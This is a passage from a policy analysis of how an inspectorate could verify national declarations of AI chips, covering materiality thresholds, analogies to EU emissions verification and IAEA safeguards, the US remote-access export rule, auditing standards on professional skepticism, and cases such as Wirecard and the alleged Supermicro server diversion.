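| Utilization is 50% | 6,300 | 3,200 |
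| The chips are 2.25 times as fast, like Nvidia's B200 | 3,500 | 1,800 |

The size of the run matters most, and it is a political choice as much as a technical one. Utilization matters less than engineers' arguments about it might suggest. The effects of the assumptions also multiply. A cheat needs only 1,400 chips with B200s, 50 percent utilization and two years of secrecy, but 43,000 with H100s, 30 percent utilization and 90 days. Because the declarant picks the conditions, the inspectorate should assume what a competent cheat could manage, which points toward the lower end of this range.

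The threshold will also go out of date. Suppose better training methods halve the operations needed for a given capability every year. After three years, a model that once took 10^26 operations takes an eighth of that, and the material number falls from 7,900 chips to about 1,000. Casper and colleagues suggest regulators revisit compute thresholds quarterly or twice a year. Most treaties can't change that quickly, so the parties would do better to agree on the formula and let a technical committee update the inputs.

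Faster chips are easier to handle, because the parties can set the threshold in computing capacity. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, close to the 15,800 that TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers* gives for the H100. The threshold of 7,900 chips becomes about 126 million TPP, which a declarant would reach by hiding either 7,900 H100s or half as many B200s.

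TPP also hides differences in training speed between bit lengths. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same for both, but a developer who trains in 8-bit can finish 10^26 operations in the same time with about half as many chips. The parties would have to specify which bit length they mean when they count operations.

A threshold of 5 percent of the fleet is much easier to enforce than one of 7,900 chips. If 250,000 of about 5 million chips are undeclared, inspectors who trace 60 random chips from suppliers' ledgers have about a 95 percent chance of reaching at least one of them. If only 7,900 are undeclared, inspectors have to trace about 1,900 chips for the same chance, which is expensive but feasible for chips that the ledgers record. Electricity data won't help at this scale, because 7,900 chips are less than 0.2 percent of the fleet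 and nobody can predict a country's data-center load that closely.

A fixed number can also seem too lenient on small declarants. If a state declares 10,000 chips but has 17,000, the hidden 7,000 would fall under the threshold, even though the state's list is nearly useless. Those chips are no more dangerous there than in a large country, so the inspectorate needn't treat them as being as serious a threat as a secret training run. It could report separately that the state's records are unreliable, and a percentage threshold would work well for that.

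### Emissions trading

The EU already applies materiality to a physical quantity. Its emissions-trading system makes power plants, factories and airlines surrender an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and an independent verifier checks their yearly reports. The verification regulation (EUR-Lex, 2025) sets materiality at 5 percent of reported emissions for small and medium-sized installations and for airlines that emit up to 500 kilotonnes a year, and at 2 percent for larger emitters.

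The lower rate only partly offsets the effect of size. An airline that emits 500 kilotonnes can be wrong by 25 kilotonnes and one that emits 600 by only 12, but one that emits 10,000 can be wrong by 200.

A rule that is lenient toward concentrated errors is tolerable for emissions because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. Twenty firms that each hide 10 kilotonnes harm the climate as much as one firm that hides 200. Such a rule is worse for chips, because an owner with 10,000 chips in one hall can carry out a training run that ten unrelated owners with 1,000 each cannot.

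Other parts of the EU regulation would transfer well. Operators must correct every misstatement that the verifier reports to them, however small. The verifier applies materiality only to the misstatements left uncorrected, deciding whether they make the report materially wrong, alone or together. Serial numbers make a chip list easy to correct, so an inspectorate could reasonably ask for every reported error to be corrected too.

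The regulation's rules for missing data also depend on who would gain from a mistake. If an operator has to fill a gap in its emissions data and can't get its method approved in time, the verifier checks that the substitute data doesn't understate emissions. In baseline reports, which affect how many free allowances an operator gets, filling a gap must not lead to understatement or overstatement. Under a chip agreement, an operator's incentives would also depend on what the declaration is used for. If the agreement caps chip numbers, an operator whose inventory system failed should count every slot in the hall as full. In a first declaration that sets a baseline for later cuts, the same assumption would benefit an operator that lost its records, because it could inflate the baseline.

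When one installation pipes carbon dioxide to another and both meter it, the verifier checks whether the uncertainty of the meters could explain the difference between their readings. If it could, both installations report the average. This would be a poor rule for chips. If a supplier says it shipped 2,000 chips and the buyer says 1,900 arrived, measurement error can't plausibly explain the difference, and the other 100 chips still have to be accounted for.

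### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) bases its thresholds on what a violator could do with nuclear material. Its glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can't be ruled out. That amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. The plutonium threshold is the same for a state with 50 tonnes of plutonium as for a state with 50 kilograms.

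The 8 kilograms of plutonium include an allowance for material lost in processing, much as the 40 percent utilization allows for idle chips. The figure is still a rough estimate, because the amount needed depends on the bomb maker's skill. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 contained about 6 kilograms. A chip threshold would similarly depend on the developer's skill, and training methods are changing much faster than bomb design.

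The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a weapon: 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. It uses these times to decide how quickly inspectors need to detect a diversion. An inspectorate could similarly distinguish chips already running in a networked hall from chips in boxes, which someone still has to house, power and connect.

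A sensible threshold is of little use if inspectors can't measure well enough to apply it. For powders and liquids, which nobody can count one by one, inspectors calculate the "material unaccounted for":

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Because every measurement is slightly off, MUF is rarely zero even when no material is missing, so inspectors have to compare it with its standard error. If they want at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and at least a 95 percent chance of detecting a given loss, the loss has to be about 3.3 standard errors (1.645 + 1.645). To detect a loss of 8 kilograms this reliably, they need a standard error below 2.4 kilograms. At a plant that processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year with a standard error of 1 percent, or 80 kilograms, the test would reliably detect only losses of about 260 kilograms or more, which is 33 significant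 quantities.

A state can exploit this. The IAEA lists "diversion into MUF" among the ways to conceal a theft of material, in which a state takes an amount small enough to pass for measurement error. It also lists diversion into the difference between the amounts the shipper and receiver report.

The same arithmetic applies to chip estimates. To detect 7,900 hidden chips with those error rates, an inspectorate needs a standard error of about 2,400 chips. To detect 4,000, it needs a standard error of about 1,200. With a standard error of 5,000, as in the earlier example of false alarms, it can reliably detect hidden chips only if there are about 16,500 or more.

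Chips resemble fuel rods more than powder because each one can be identified individually. An operator should therefore be able to list any unaccounted-for chips by serial number, and ideally there would be none. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, proposes a chip counterpart to the itemized inventories that nuclear facilities file. Data-center operators would submit confidential "Hardware Inventory Reports" covering chips, servers, memory, storage, networking and cooling. She rates the idea as conceptually sound but not very feasible in the short term, because no existing authority could demand such reports.

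### The US threshold of November 2026

The new US export rule contains the most relevant current threshold for computing capacity. Previously, US controls covered shipping chips but generally not renting them out. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 official opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export controls. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it couldn't buy.

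The rule now requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the center will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. TechPowerUp converts this to roughly 750 H100s or 330 B200s.

At 40 percent utilization, 750 H100s would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year, so a training run of 10^26 operations would take them more than ten years. But the Bureau of Industry and Security describes its target as a level of computing power usable for training or running advanced models, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. A low threshold also does less damage under a licensing rule than in a treaty. Crossing it only obliges someone to apply for a license, which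 officials consider case by case, whereas a finding that a state's declaration is materially false could end an agreement. An inspectorate that adopted 12,000,000 TPP as its materiality threshold would be looking for stocks a tenth the size of the one in the worked example.

Real contracts can easily exceed the US threshold. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips through Norway* (Morales, 2026) describes an arrangement between TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and the British company Nscale. Two thousand B200s total about 72 million TPP, six times the threshold. Over a year they could perform nearly 6 × 10^25 operations, a little over half of the 10^26 run. The arrangement predates the rule, which also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users.

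The rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers" so that an operator can't stay under the threshold by dividing a large cluster among several buildings. Morrison Foerster describe these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Four linked sites that each provide 10 million TPP count as 40 million. But a customer that rents 10 million TPP from each of ten unlinked data centers gets 100 million without taking any of them over the threshold.

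The law firm Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to assess whether the government would count their compute together, and whether to keep the compute that serves customers from the restricted countries separate from the rest. This is ordinary legal advice, and it shows how quickly operators arrange their business around a published threshold. An inspectorate should probably count all chips under common control together, whether or not they are linked, because an operator can connect two data halls after the inspectors have left.

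### How declarants could game the count

Casper and colleagues expect developers to practice "creative compliance" if the rules on what to count are loose. Their example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek reported had direct development costs of under $6 million. That figure left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that the company had used to teach V3. Casper and colleagues want developers to count everything that goes into a project and to file an itemized report that justifies each estimate and exemption.

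For chips, a convenient exemption would be a category such as "under repair" or "for testing". If chips in that category don't count, operators are likely to put working chips in it. An itemized declaration would list each excluded chip by serial number with the reason for its exclusion, so that inspectors could see whether the category grows from year to year.

They also recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, partly because each can catch errors or fraud in the other. An inspectorate could likewise set a spending threshold alongside its chip threshold. At $30,000 a chip, 7,900 chips cost $237 million, so it could investigate any undeclared hardware spending of that size even if it had found no chips. The working threshold of 4,000 chips would correspond to $120 million.

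Casper and colleagues accept that developers will have to estimate some quantities, and suggest that regulators publish tolerable error margins. A margin is risky close to a threshold. Suppose supervision starts at 10^26 operations and the regulator accepts estimates within 20 percent of the true value. A developer whose run took 1.2 × 10^26 operations could report 9.6 × 10^25 and escape supervision without breaking the accuracy rule. The regulator can avoid this by requiring supervision whenever the reported number plus the margin reaches the threshold. Some developers with runs just below 10^26 would then face supervision unnecessarily, which would give them a useful incentive to measure more precisely.

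### When a few chips are material

The EU lets verifiers treat an emissions error below the 5 or 2 percent level as material if its size, nature and circumstances justify it. A chip inspectorate would need similar discretion, guided by a list of considerations like the one in the SEC's 1999 bulletin but written for chips.

Location is probably the most important factor. If 300 chips are missing from the list but sit in a declared hall, inspectors can count them and move on. If the same 300 are in an undeclared building, the list of buildings is incomplete too, and inspectors don't know how many others it leaves out.

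A case from November 2026 shows that even a very small number of chips can deserve attention. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips turned up at a data center in Shanghai, where a company had pledged it as security for a $14 million loan. The server maker Gigabyte said the rack was a licensed sample that it had shipped to Malaysia in late 2025, but nobody has confirmed how it reached China, according to *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (Voltgrid News, 2026). A rack of this model holds 72 chips, about 2 percent of the material amount in the worked example even after adjusting for their higher speed. But other racks could have taken the same route, so an inspectorate would want to find it even if it considered this rack immaterial on its own.

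A threshold in TPP already gives faster chips more weight, so inspectors shouldn't count speed again when they consider chip generation. The newest chips may still deserve extra attention because few people can buy them casually. An undeclared rack of this year's model probably involved a purchase order, an export license and a signature, so it is less likely to be an oversight than a forgotten box of five-year-old chips.

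The materiality of hidden chips depends partly on how they are networked. Four thousand chips spread across 500 university servers are poorly suited to a large training run, but they would be well suited to one if they were in a single hall with fast connections. Scattered chips should count for only slightly less toward the threshold, because one run can span several sites. Inspectors could also check equipment other than chips. An operator that declares 2,000 chips but has bought high-speed switches for 8,000 should explain what the switches are for.

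An omission can also matter because it helps the declarant evade a rule. If a state with a cap of 100,000 chips declares 99,500 and has 101,000, the 1,500 undeclared chips conceal a breach. The other parties would want to know, even if those chips add little to what the state could do with the rest. Repeated omissions also deserve more weight, especially after a warning.

These considerations should be used only to treat small misstatements as material, not to excuse large ones. Companies have persuaded regulators to treat errors of 20 percent of earnings as immaterial, and a government would have better lawyers and more to offer in return. If undeclared chips exceed the fixed threshold, the misstatement should be material even if the chips are old, scattered and in a declared building.

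### Many small omissions

The material amount has to apply to the whole country, with a lower limit for each site, as in the audit of a company with several branches. If 40 sites each leave out 300 chips, no site comes close to the working threshold of 4,000, yet the country has 12,000 undeclared chips. A country-wide amount is also needed if companies file their own declarations. Twenty companies that could each hide 7,000 chips without a material misstatement could hide 140,000 between them, and a government might be able to bring the chips together. As in a financial audit, overstatements elsewhere shouldn't cancel these omissions.

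A state can exceed the materiality threshold gradually, so the inspectorate has to count the state's whole undeclared stock, including chips left over from earlier years. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity at once, from protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts that add up to one. A state that hides 1,500 chips a year has 9,000 after six years, which is over the threshold of 7,900, although it hid less than a fifth of the threshold each year.

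Adding up the years also improves the chance of detection, but slowly. If the inspectorate accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and its yearly estimate of new undeclared chips has a standard error of 2,400, it has about a 15 percent chance of noticing 1,500 hidden chips in a single year. After six years, the hidden chips total 9,000, six times as many. If the errors in different years are independent, the standard error of the total has grown only by a factor of the square root of six, to about 5,900. The chance of detection is now about 45 percent, but the state has already passed the threshold. If the yearly errors share a cause, such as a distributor that always underreports its sales, they won't average out and the chance may be lower.

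Tracing individual chips protects against slow accumulation better than comparing totals does, because a serial number that inspectors couldn't account for in the first year is still on their list in the sixth.

### Published or confidential thresholds

The IAEA's 8 kilograms, the EU's 5 percent and the US threshold of 12,000,000 TPP are all public. Publishing a threshold lets states know what they have agreed to and protects the inspectorate from the charge that it holds friends and rivals to different standards. The drawback is that a cheat who knows the threshold can stay just below it.

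A secret threshold wouldn't stay secret for long. An international inspectorate employs people from many countries, some of whom share information with their governments. A declarant could also infer the threshold from the gaps inspectors question. If they ask about a gap of 3,000 chips one year and ignore a gap of 1,500 the next, the threshold probably lies between the two. And if a state learned of the threshold only after being accused, its diplomats could plausibly complain that the inspectorate had chosen it to fit the case.

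The IAEA publishes its significant quantities but keeps its annual plan for each state internal. That plan includes a schedule of inspection activities, which the agency can change during the year. A chip inspectorate could likewise publish the material amount of 7,900 chips and the formula behind it, but keep the working threshold, the sample sizes and the sites it intends to visit confidential.

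The inspectorate could also change the working threshold at random. Suppose that each year it draws a number between 1,000 and 4,000, with every value equally likely, and investigates any unexplained gap above that number. If it measures gaps accurately, a state that hides 3,900 chips has about a 3 percent chance of escaping investigation that year. A state that hides 2,500 has a 50 percent chance of escaping in any one year and a one in eight chance of escaping three years in a row. Years with a low draw would produce more false alarms, so the inspectorate would have to treat these investigations as routine.

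## Professional skepticism and the weight given to evidence

When inspectors question a gap, the declarant will usually offer an explanation, and the inspectors have to decide how far to believe it. Suppose an operator accounts for 3,000 missing chips with a letter, apparently from a repair company, saying that the company has them. The letter may be genuine or forged by the operator.

Auditors are supposed to read such a letter with professional skepticism. IAASB's *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (2025) takes its definition from the general international auditing standard, ISA 200, which combines a questioning mind, alertness to signs of error or fraud, and a critical assessment of the evidence. In this case a skeptical inspector would call the repair company on a number she had found herself, then ask to see the chips.

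### Neutrality and presumptive doubt

Researchers read the definition in two ways. On the neutral reading, an auditor starts with no view about whether managers are honest. An older US standard took this approach, instructing auditors to assume neither dishonesty nor unquestioned honesty. On the other reading, called presumptive doubt, she starts by supposing that the figure may well be wrong and accepts it only if the evidence persuades her. Mark Nelson, an accounting professor who reviewed the research in 2009, leaned toward the second reading. He considered an auditor more skeptical if she needed more persuasive evidence before accepting a figure.

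A small calculation shows what the choice costs. An operator says that a hall contains 5,000 chips. The neutral inspector goes by past inspections, in which one hall in ten was materially short, while the doubter starts at 50 percent. Both then see evidence that every honest operator could produce and that one cheat in 20 could fake. If p is the chance they started with and f is the share of cheats who could fake the evidence, the chance that the hall is short is now

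p × f ÷ (p × f + 1 − p).

That comes to about 0.6 percent for the neutral inspector and 4.8 percent for the doubter. To become as confident as her colleague, the doubter needs evidence that only one cheat in 180 could fake, a standard nine times as strict. A new inspectorate would also have no past inspections to go by, so its neutral starting point would be partly a guess.

The IAASB had to choose between these attitudes when it revised its fraud standard, ISA 240. According to the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025), some commenters on the draft wanted a "suspicious mindset" and stronger verbs such as "challenge". The board refused because it didn't want to blur the line between an ordinary audit and a forensic one, which investigates suspected wrongdoing.

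The revised standard still contains some presumptive doubt. The IAASB tells auditors to presume a risk of fraud in how a company records revenue, and to treat managers' power to override controls as a fraud risk whatever they think of the managers. Auditors can therefore stay neutral about people while presuming risk where fraud tends to occur. An inspectorate could likewise treat undeclared chips as a fraud risk in every country, so it would not have to rank governments by honesty.

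### What the revised fraud standard changed

The old standard told auditors to stay skeptical "notwithstanding" their past experience of the managers' honesty. The board deleted that phrase. Some commenters wanted to keep it as a reminder to set old impressions aside, but the board thought it drew attention to those impressions, and it wants auditors to bring a "fresh pair of eyes" to each audit. Auditors may still use what they found last year. Similarly, an inspectorate would not check fewer chips at an ally's data centers because the past ten years of visits had been pleasant.

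A new requirement bars auditors from designing tests that favor procedures likely to support what managers have told them, or that avoid procedures that might contradict it. An inspector checking an operator's claim that a hall was empty in March could ask the operator for its March inventory or the grid company for the March meter readings. The inventory will almost certainly support the claim, so she shouldn't rely on it alone.

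Auditors must now follow up inconsistent answers from anyone in the organization. In a compute audit, if the site manager says that technicians removed 400 chips in May and a technician remembers doing it in July, the inspectors have to find out why, even though the discrepancy could easily be a lapse of memory.

Auditors must also reassess the risk of fraud before they conclude. Another standard already contained a general version of this duty, and the revised standard applies it to fraud specifically. Suppose inspectors rated a site low-risk in March. Since then, the operator has sent one set of delivery notes late, supplied copies instead of some originals, and changed its account of a locked room. It gave a plausible reason each time, and nobody revised the rating. Before concluding, the team has to ask whether the low rating still fits everything it has seen and, if not, whether it has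 enough evidence. The board also warns that time pressure is often greatest near the end of an audit, when awkward evidence may turn up.

Forged records caused the most disagreement. The old fraud standard said that auditors could accept records as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise. The board removed this sentence, but ISA 200 still contains the same idea. Accounting firms feared that readers would think the deletion required auditors to authenticate every record, while regulators wanted the board to remove the idea from ISA 200 as well. The board referred the question about ISA 200 to the team revising its evidence standards.

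The duty has changed less than the argument suggests. Auditors must investigate if something makes them believe a document isn't authentic, but they needn't run tests designed to find forgeries. The IAASB's examples of warning signs include duplicate serial numbers, unfamiliar logos, and a file last edited after its supposed completion date. Auditors can then question managers, contact the third party directly, bring in an expert, or use authentication software.

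Checking that documents are authentic would only partly protect a chip inspectorate. To judge authenticity, the IAASB asks whether the stated source produced the document, whether it had the authority to do so, and whether anyone has improperly altered the document. An export certificate that a real customs service issued with false contents would pass all three tests. When the declarant is a government, inspectors should worry more about false statements in genuine documents than about forgery.

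### Ranking the evidence

Auditors generally put the most trust in what they observe themselves, then in what outsiders confirm to them directly, then in what the audited party supplies. The PCAOB's evidence standard ranks knowledgeable independent sources above internal ones, evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence that reaches her through others, and originals above copies. These are tendencies with many exceptions; for example, a careful supplier's ledger may be better evidence than an auditor's own glance at a sealed crate.

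Some kinds of evidence rank above others because they are harder for a cheat to produce. The table uses the earlier example of the hall with 5,000 declared chips and the neutral inspector who starts at 10 percent. The shares of cheats who could produce each kind of evidence are invented for illustration, and in this example honest operators can always produce it.

| Evidence | Share of cheats who could produce it | Chance that the hall is materially short |
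|---|---|---|
| The operator's own list | 100% | 10% |
| Photographs of full racks, taken by the operator | 80% | 8.2% |
| The supplier's confirmation that it delivered the chips | 30% | 3.2% |
| Inspectors' own test of randomly chosen chips | 5% | 0.6% |

The operator's list, however neatly formatted, does not change the inspector's estimate of the chance that the operator is cheating. If she obtains both the confirmation and her own test, and a cheat would have to fake them separately, only 1.5 percent of cheats could produce both, and the chance falls to about 0.2 percent. But if both pieces of evidence come from the same liar, they count as one.

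The reliability of second-rank evidence depends heavily on how the auditor handles the request, called an external confirmation. She chooses whom to ask, finds the address independently, sends the request herself, and receives the reply directly. If the company supplies the address or forwards the reply, it can substitute its own answer.

The wording of the request also matters. An inspectorate could ask a supplier, "Our records show 2,000 chips delivered to this operator; do you agree?" A busy clerk may tick "yes" without checking. The inspectorate could instead leave the number blank for the supplier to fill in. This will probably get fewer replies, but whoever answers has to look the number up. If the supplier doesn't reply, the inspectors have learned nothing about the chips and need another test, such as tracing the supplier's shipping records.

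### McKesson & Robbins and Wirecard

American auditors adopted the two best-known tests of this kind, counting inventory and writing to customers, after a 1938 scandal at McKesson & Robbins, a large drug company. Its president, known as F. Donald Coster, was really a convicted swindler named Philip Musica. He and three brothers, who also used false names, invented a trade in crude drugs. The company reported assets of about $87 million at the end of 1937, but about $10 million of its inventory and $9 million of its customers' debts did not exist.

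The auditors, Price, Waterhouse & Co., had examined the paperwork, which was consistent because the brothers had produced it. The auditors hadn't gone to see the drugs or written to the customers, and professional standards did not yet require them to. The company's treasurer exposed the fraud after noticing that the drug business kept reporting profits but never produced any cash. In 1939 the American Institute of Accountants made observing inventories and confirming receivables normal audit procedures.

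Wirecard, a German payments company, shows how confirmation can fail. The company reported €1.9 billion in trust accounts, supposedly at two banks in the Philippines. In June 2020 its auditor, EY, refused to approve the 2019 accounts because it had received false confirmations of those balances. Both banks said that Wirecard was not a customer, and the company filed for insolvency within days. The Financial Times reported that in audits for earlier years, when the money was supposedly at a bank in Singapore, EY had relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee, and had not asked the bank.

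A bank balance is about the easiest item in a company's accounts to confirm, since the bank has the exact figure. EY's evidence appeared to come from an outside party but had passed through people with an interest in the answer, so it belonged near the operator's photographs in the table. The current US standard on confirmation, which the PCAOB adopted in 2023, requires auditors to confirm cash held by third parties or get the information directly from the outside source.

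Even a third party's direct reply is weak evidence if that party is helping the cheat. An inspectorate should therefore consider what a supplier or warehouse owner would gain from a false answer before deciding how much weight to give its confirmation.

### The Supermicro indictment

A US criminal case over AI servers raises the same problem. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to China. They are Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. Gerut (2026) reported in May, in *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China*, that Liaw had pleaded not guilty. The indictment doesn't name Supermicro, which says it is a victim. The account below is the prosecutors' allegation,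 and the defendants are presumed innocent.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a company in Southeast Asia that bought about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025. The buyer claimed to be the end user but allegedly shipped servers on to China. Supermicro's compliance staff wanted to see the equipment, so the defendants allegedly filled the buyer's storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas ("dummy" servers).

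Supermicro's staff carried out two audits. According to *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (Gerut, 2026), the indictment alleges that Chang arranged for a "friendly" Supermicro employee to do the first, in 2024. The second, in August 2025, was supposed to be stricter, but the compliance worker was allegedly off site during the audit, being entertained at the buyer's expense. Sun allegedly told Liaw afterward that the second audit had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses.

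Anyone who read a report of that August audit would probably have taken it for direct observation, the strongest kind of evidence. If the allegation is true, the compliance worker didn't see the servers, and the figure of 2,107 deserved no more trust than the buyer's own list.

The rule that came out of McKesson & Robbins fits best. Under ISA 501, the international standard on inventory, an auditor attends the count, inspects the goods, and makes her own test counts. If someone else is storing the goods, she can ask the custodian for confirmation or inspect them herself. The rule wouldn't have bound anyone here, because the servers belonged to a customer and this was a company's compliance check rather than a financial audit. It would still have been a good rule to follow, provided the auditor inspected the servers, since the customer was allegedly part of the scheme and asking it for confirmation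 would have been useless.

The revised fraud standard also requires auditors to make their choice and timing of tests partly unpredictable, which would have helped here. Sun allegedly said that the staging would need about 100 people, and nobody can assemble 100 people for a visit they don't know about. An operator with an hour's notice couldn't easily fill three warehouses, though it could still claim to have lost a key to keep the auditors out.

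Having an inspector present wouldn't have been enough on its own. In December 2025 the Commerce Department sent an officer to check the servers, and the defendants allegedly used replicas again to try to pass the inspection. A person who counts boxes and reads serial numbers off stickers hasn't directly observed the chips inside. To do that, inspectors should choose machines at random, have someone switch them on, and get the hardware to report its identity.

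### Where Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence fits

Software can do this last check remotely. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia said on November 30, 2026, that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its free monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, to help combat smuggling. Nvidia had originally presented the service as an optional tool for keeping data centers running well.

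The operator installs a small program on each server. The program collects measurements of the chip's configuration, signed with the chip's own certificate, and sends them to Nvidia. A separate Nvidia service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. In its launch post, Nvidia says these checks run daily or on demand. A plastic replica can't produce a valid signature, so the test is much better than reading stickers.

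The signature check works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, though the service can monitor the older Hopper chips in other ways. The servers in the Supermicro indictment reportedly contained both H200s, which are Hopper chips, and B200s, which are Blackwell chips, so the check would have covered only the B200s.

The evidence about location is weaker. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, describes a feature that can indicate which country a chip is in. The dashboard also groups machines by "compute zone", but NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* explains that new machines appear as "Unassigned" until the user puts them in a zone. If an operator assigns a rack to "Malaysia", the dashboard will list it under Malaysia, and an inspector might mistake that label for a measured position.

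The service's outputs therefore belong at different levels of the ranking.

| Output | Who produces it | How far an inspectorate could rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed check of a chip's identity and configuration | The chip, with Nvidia checking the signature | As an outsider's confirmation, if Nvidia sends the result directly |
| Estimate of the country | Nvidia's location feature | As a rough outside confirmation |
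| Compute zone | The operator | As the operator's own statement |
| Inventory report that the operator downloads and forwards | Nvidia's service, but the file passes through the operator | As the operator's own statement, because anyone can edit the file |

Like any declared list, the dashboard shows only the machines that someone has enrolled, so inspectors would still have to compare the enrolled serial numbers with Nvidia's sales records. They should also keep their own copies of the results, since the service retains data for 365 days by default and users can change that period.

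Whether Nvidia counts as independent depends on who is being audited. It is an outsider to a cloud company in Malaysia, though it earns money from that company. In an audit of the United States, it would be a domestic company under the declarant's laws, and a Chinese inspector could reasonably want more evidence than its word. When Nvidia announced the software, it tried to reassure customers who worry that its chips could be used against them, saying that the chips contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

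### How often auditors find fraud

Better evidence helps only if auditors notice what is wrong with it, and their record on fraud is modest. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) covers 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Auditors brought about 10 percent of them to light, the SEC about 7 percent, and employees 17 percent.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, found an even smaller share in its 2024 report on 1,921 cases worldwide. External auditors were the first to detect the fraud in 3 percent of cases. Tips led to detection in 43 percent, and more than half of the tips came from employees. The 3 percent figure probably makes auditors look worse than they are, because most of the ACFE's cases involve theft, often of amounts too small to be material, and external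 auditors don't design their tests to find those.

Both studies cover only discovered frauds. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, uses the 2002 collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how many go undiscovered. Andersen's former clients had to find new auditors and came under unusually close scrutiny, so their old frauds were more likely to surface than those at other companies. If Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest to begin with, the difference in discovered frauds shows how many normally stay hidden. The paper estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, and that about 10 percent of large public companies are committing securities fraud in any given year.

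These figures don't show whether skepticism works. Auditors may miss frauds because they are too trusting, or because a good forger would fool a skeptic too. Nor can anyone count the managers who decided not to cheat because they expected an audit. The Andersen result suggests that auditors find more when they look more closely, which is encouraging for an inspectorate that has the resources to do so.

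### The penalty for finding nothing

Auditors also have a personal reason not to investigate too thoroughly. In a 2016 experiment, Brazel, Jackson, Schaefer and Stewart asked experienced auditors to evaluate a junior colleague who had followed up a suspicious inconsistency. The colleague's judgment and work were the same in every case, but evaluators rewarded the colleague when the follow-up uncovered a misstatement and gave significantly lower ratings when it found an innocent explanation. IFAC's *Research Insights Auditor Professional Skepticism Part I* notes that the penalty appeared even when the superior had approved the extra work beforehand.

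At least one replication, *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues, 2019), found the same penalty, and its attempt to reduce the penalty failed.

Rewarding skeptical auditors even when they find nothing can make them less skeptical later. *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* (Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer, 2021) reports three experiments. The first gave 112 practicing auditors with three to five years of experience a scenario containing a minor, moderate or severe red flag. Auditors took a reward for fruitless skepticism as an unexpectedly good result, then became cautious and avoided risking another costly search. They became less sensitive to red flags on later tasks and less willing to tell their managers about severe ones.

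When a supervisor consistently rewarded justified skepticism, by contrast, auditors became less afraid of the downside and more skeptical. The experiments used hypothetical cases, so the size of the effect in a real firm is uncertain. But the mechanism is plausible, and it would probably be stronger in an inspectorate, where a fruitless search can annoy a government as well as a supervisor.

Fruitless searches would be common there. In the earlier example of 1,000 site declarations, 49 of the 68 alarms were false. An inspector who correctly follows up five such alarms, picked at random, has about a 19 percent chance of finding nothing at all:

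(49/68)^5 ≈ 0.19.

Out of 100 equally good inspectors, about 19 would find nothing. If their superiors rated them on results, the inspectors who kept their jobs would learn to investigate only when they were nearly certain of finding something.

An inspectorate should therefore rate the decision to investigate before anyone knows the result. The inspector would write down what she noticed, the best innocent explanation, and what the follow-up would cost. A reviewer outside her team would grade that note and seal the grade until the end of the year. This wouldn't protect an inspector who demands a full recount over one worn label, since the note would show how little evidence she had.

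Reviewers also need to look at alarms that inspectors chose not to pursue. Otherwise an inspector who is too timid to write notes will never get a bad grade. The inspectorate could reopen a random sample of those cases, or plant known discrepancies in practice inspections and see who reports them.

### Doubt and cooperation

The main objection to this skepticism is that people stop cooperating with someone who treats them as liars. The objection deserves some weight, because the ACFE's figures suggest that tips uncover far more fraud than auditors do. A technician who resents the inspectors is less likely to tell them about a hall that isn't on the list. A government that feels accused may also do only what the agreement requires and let its lawyers answer every question.

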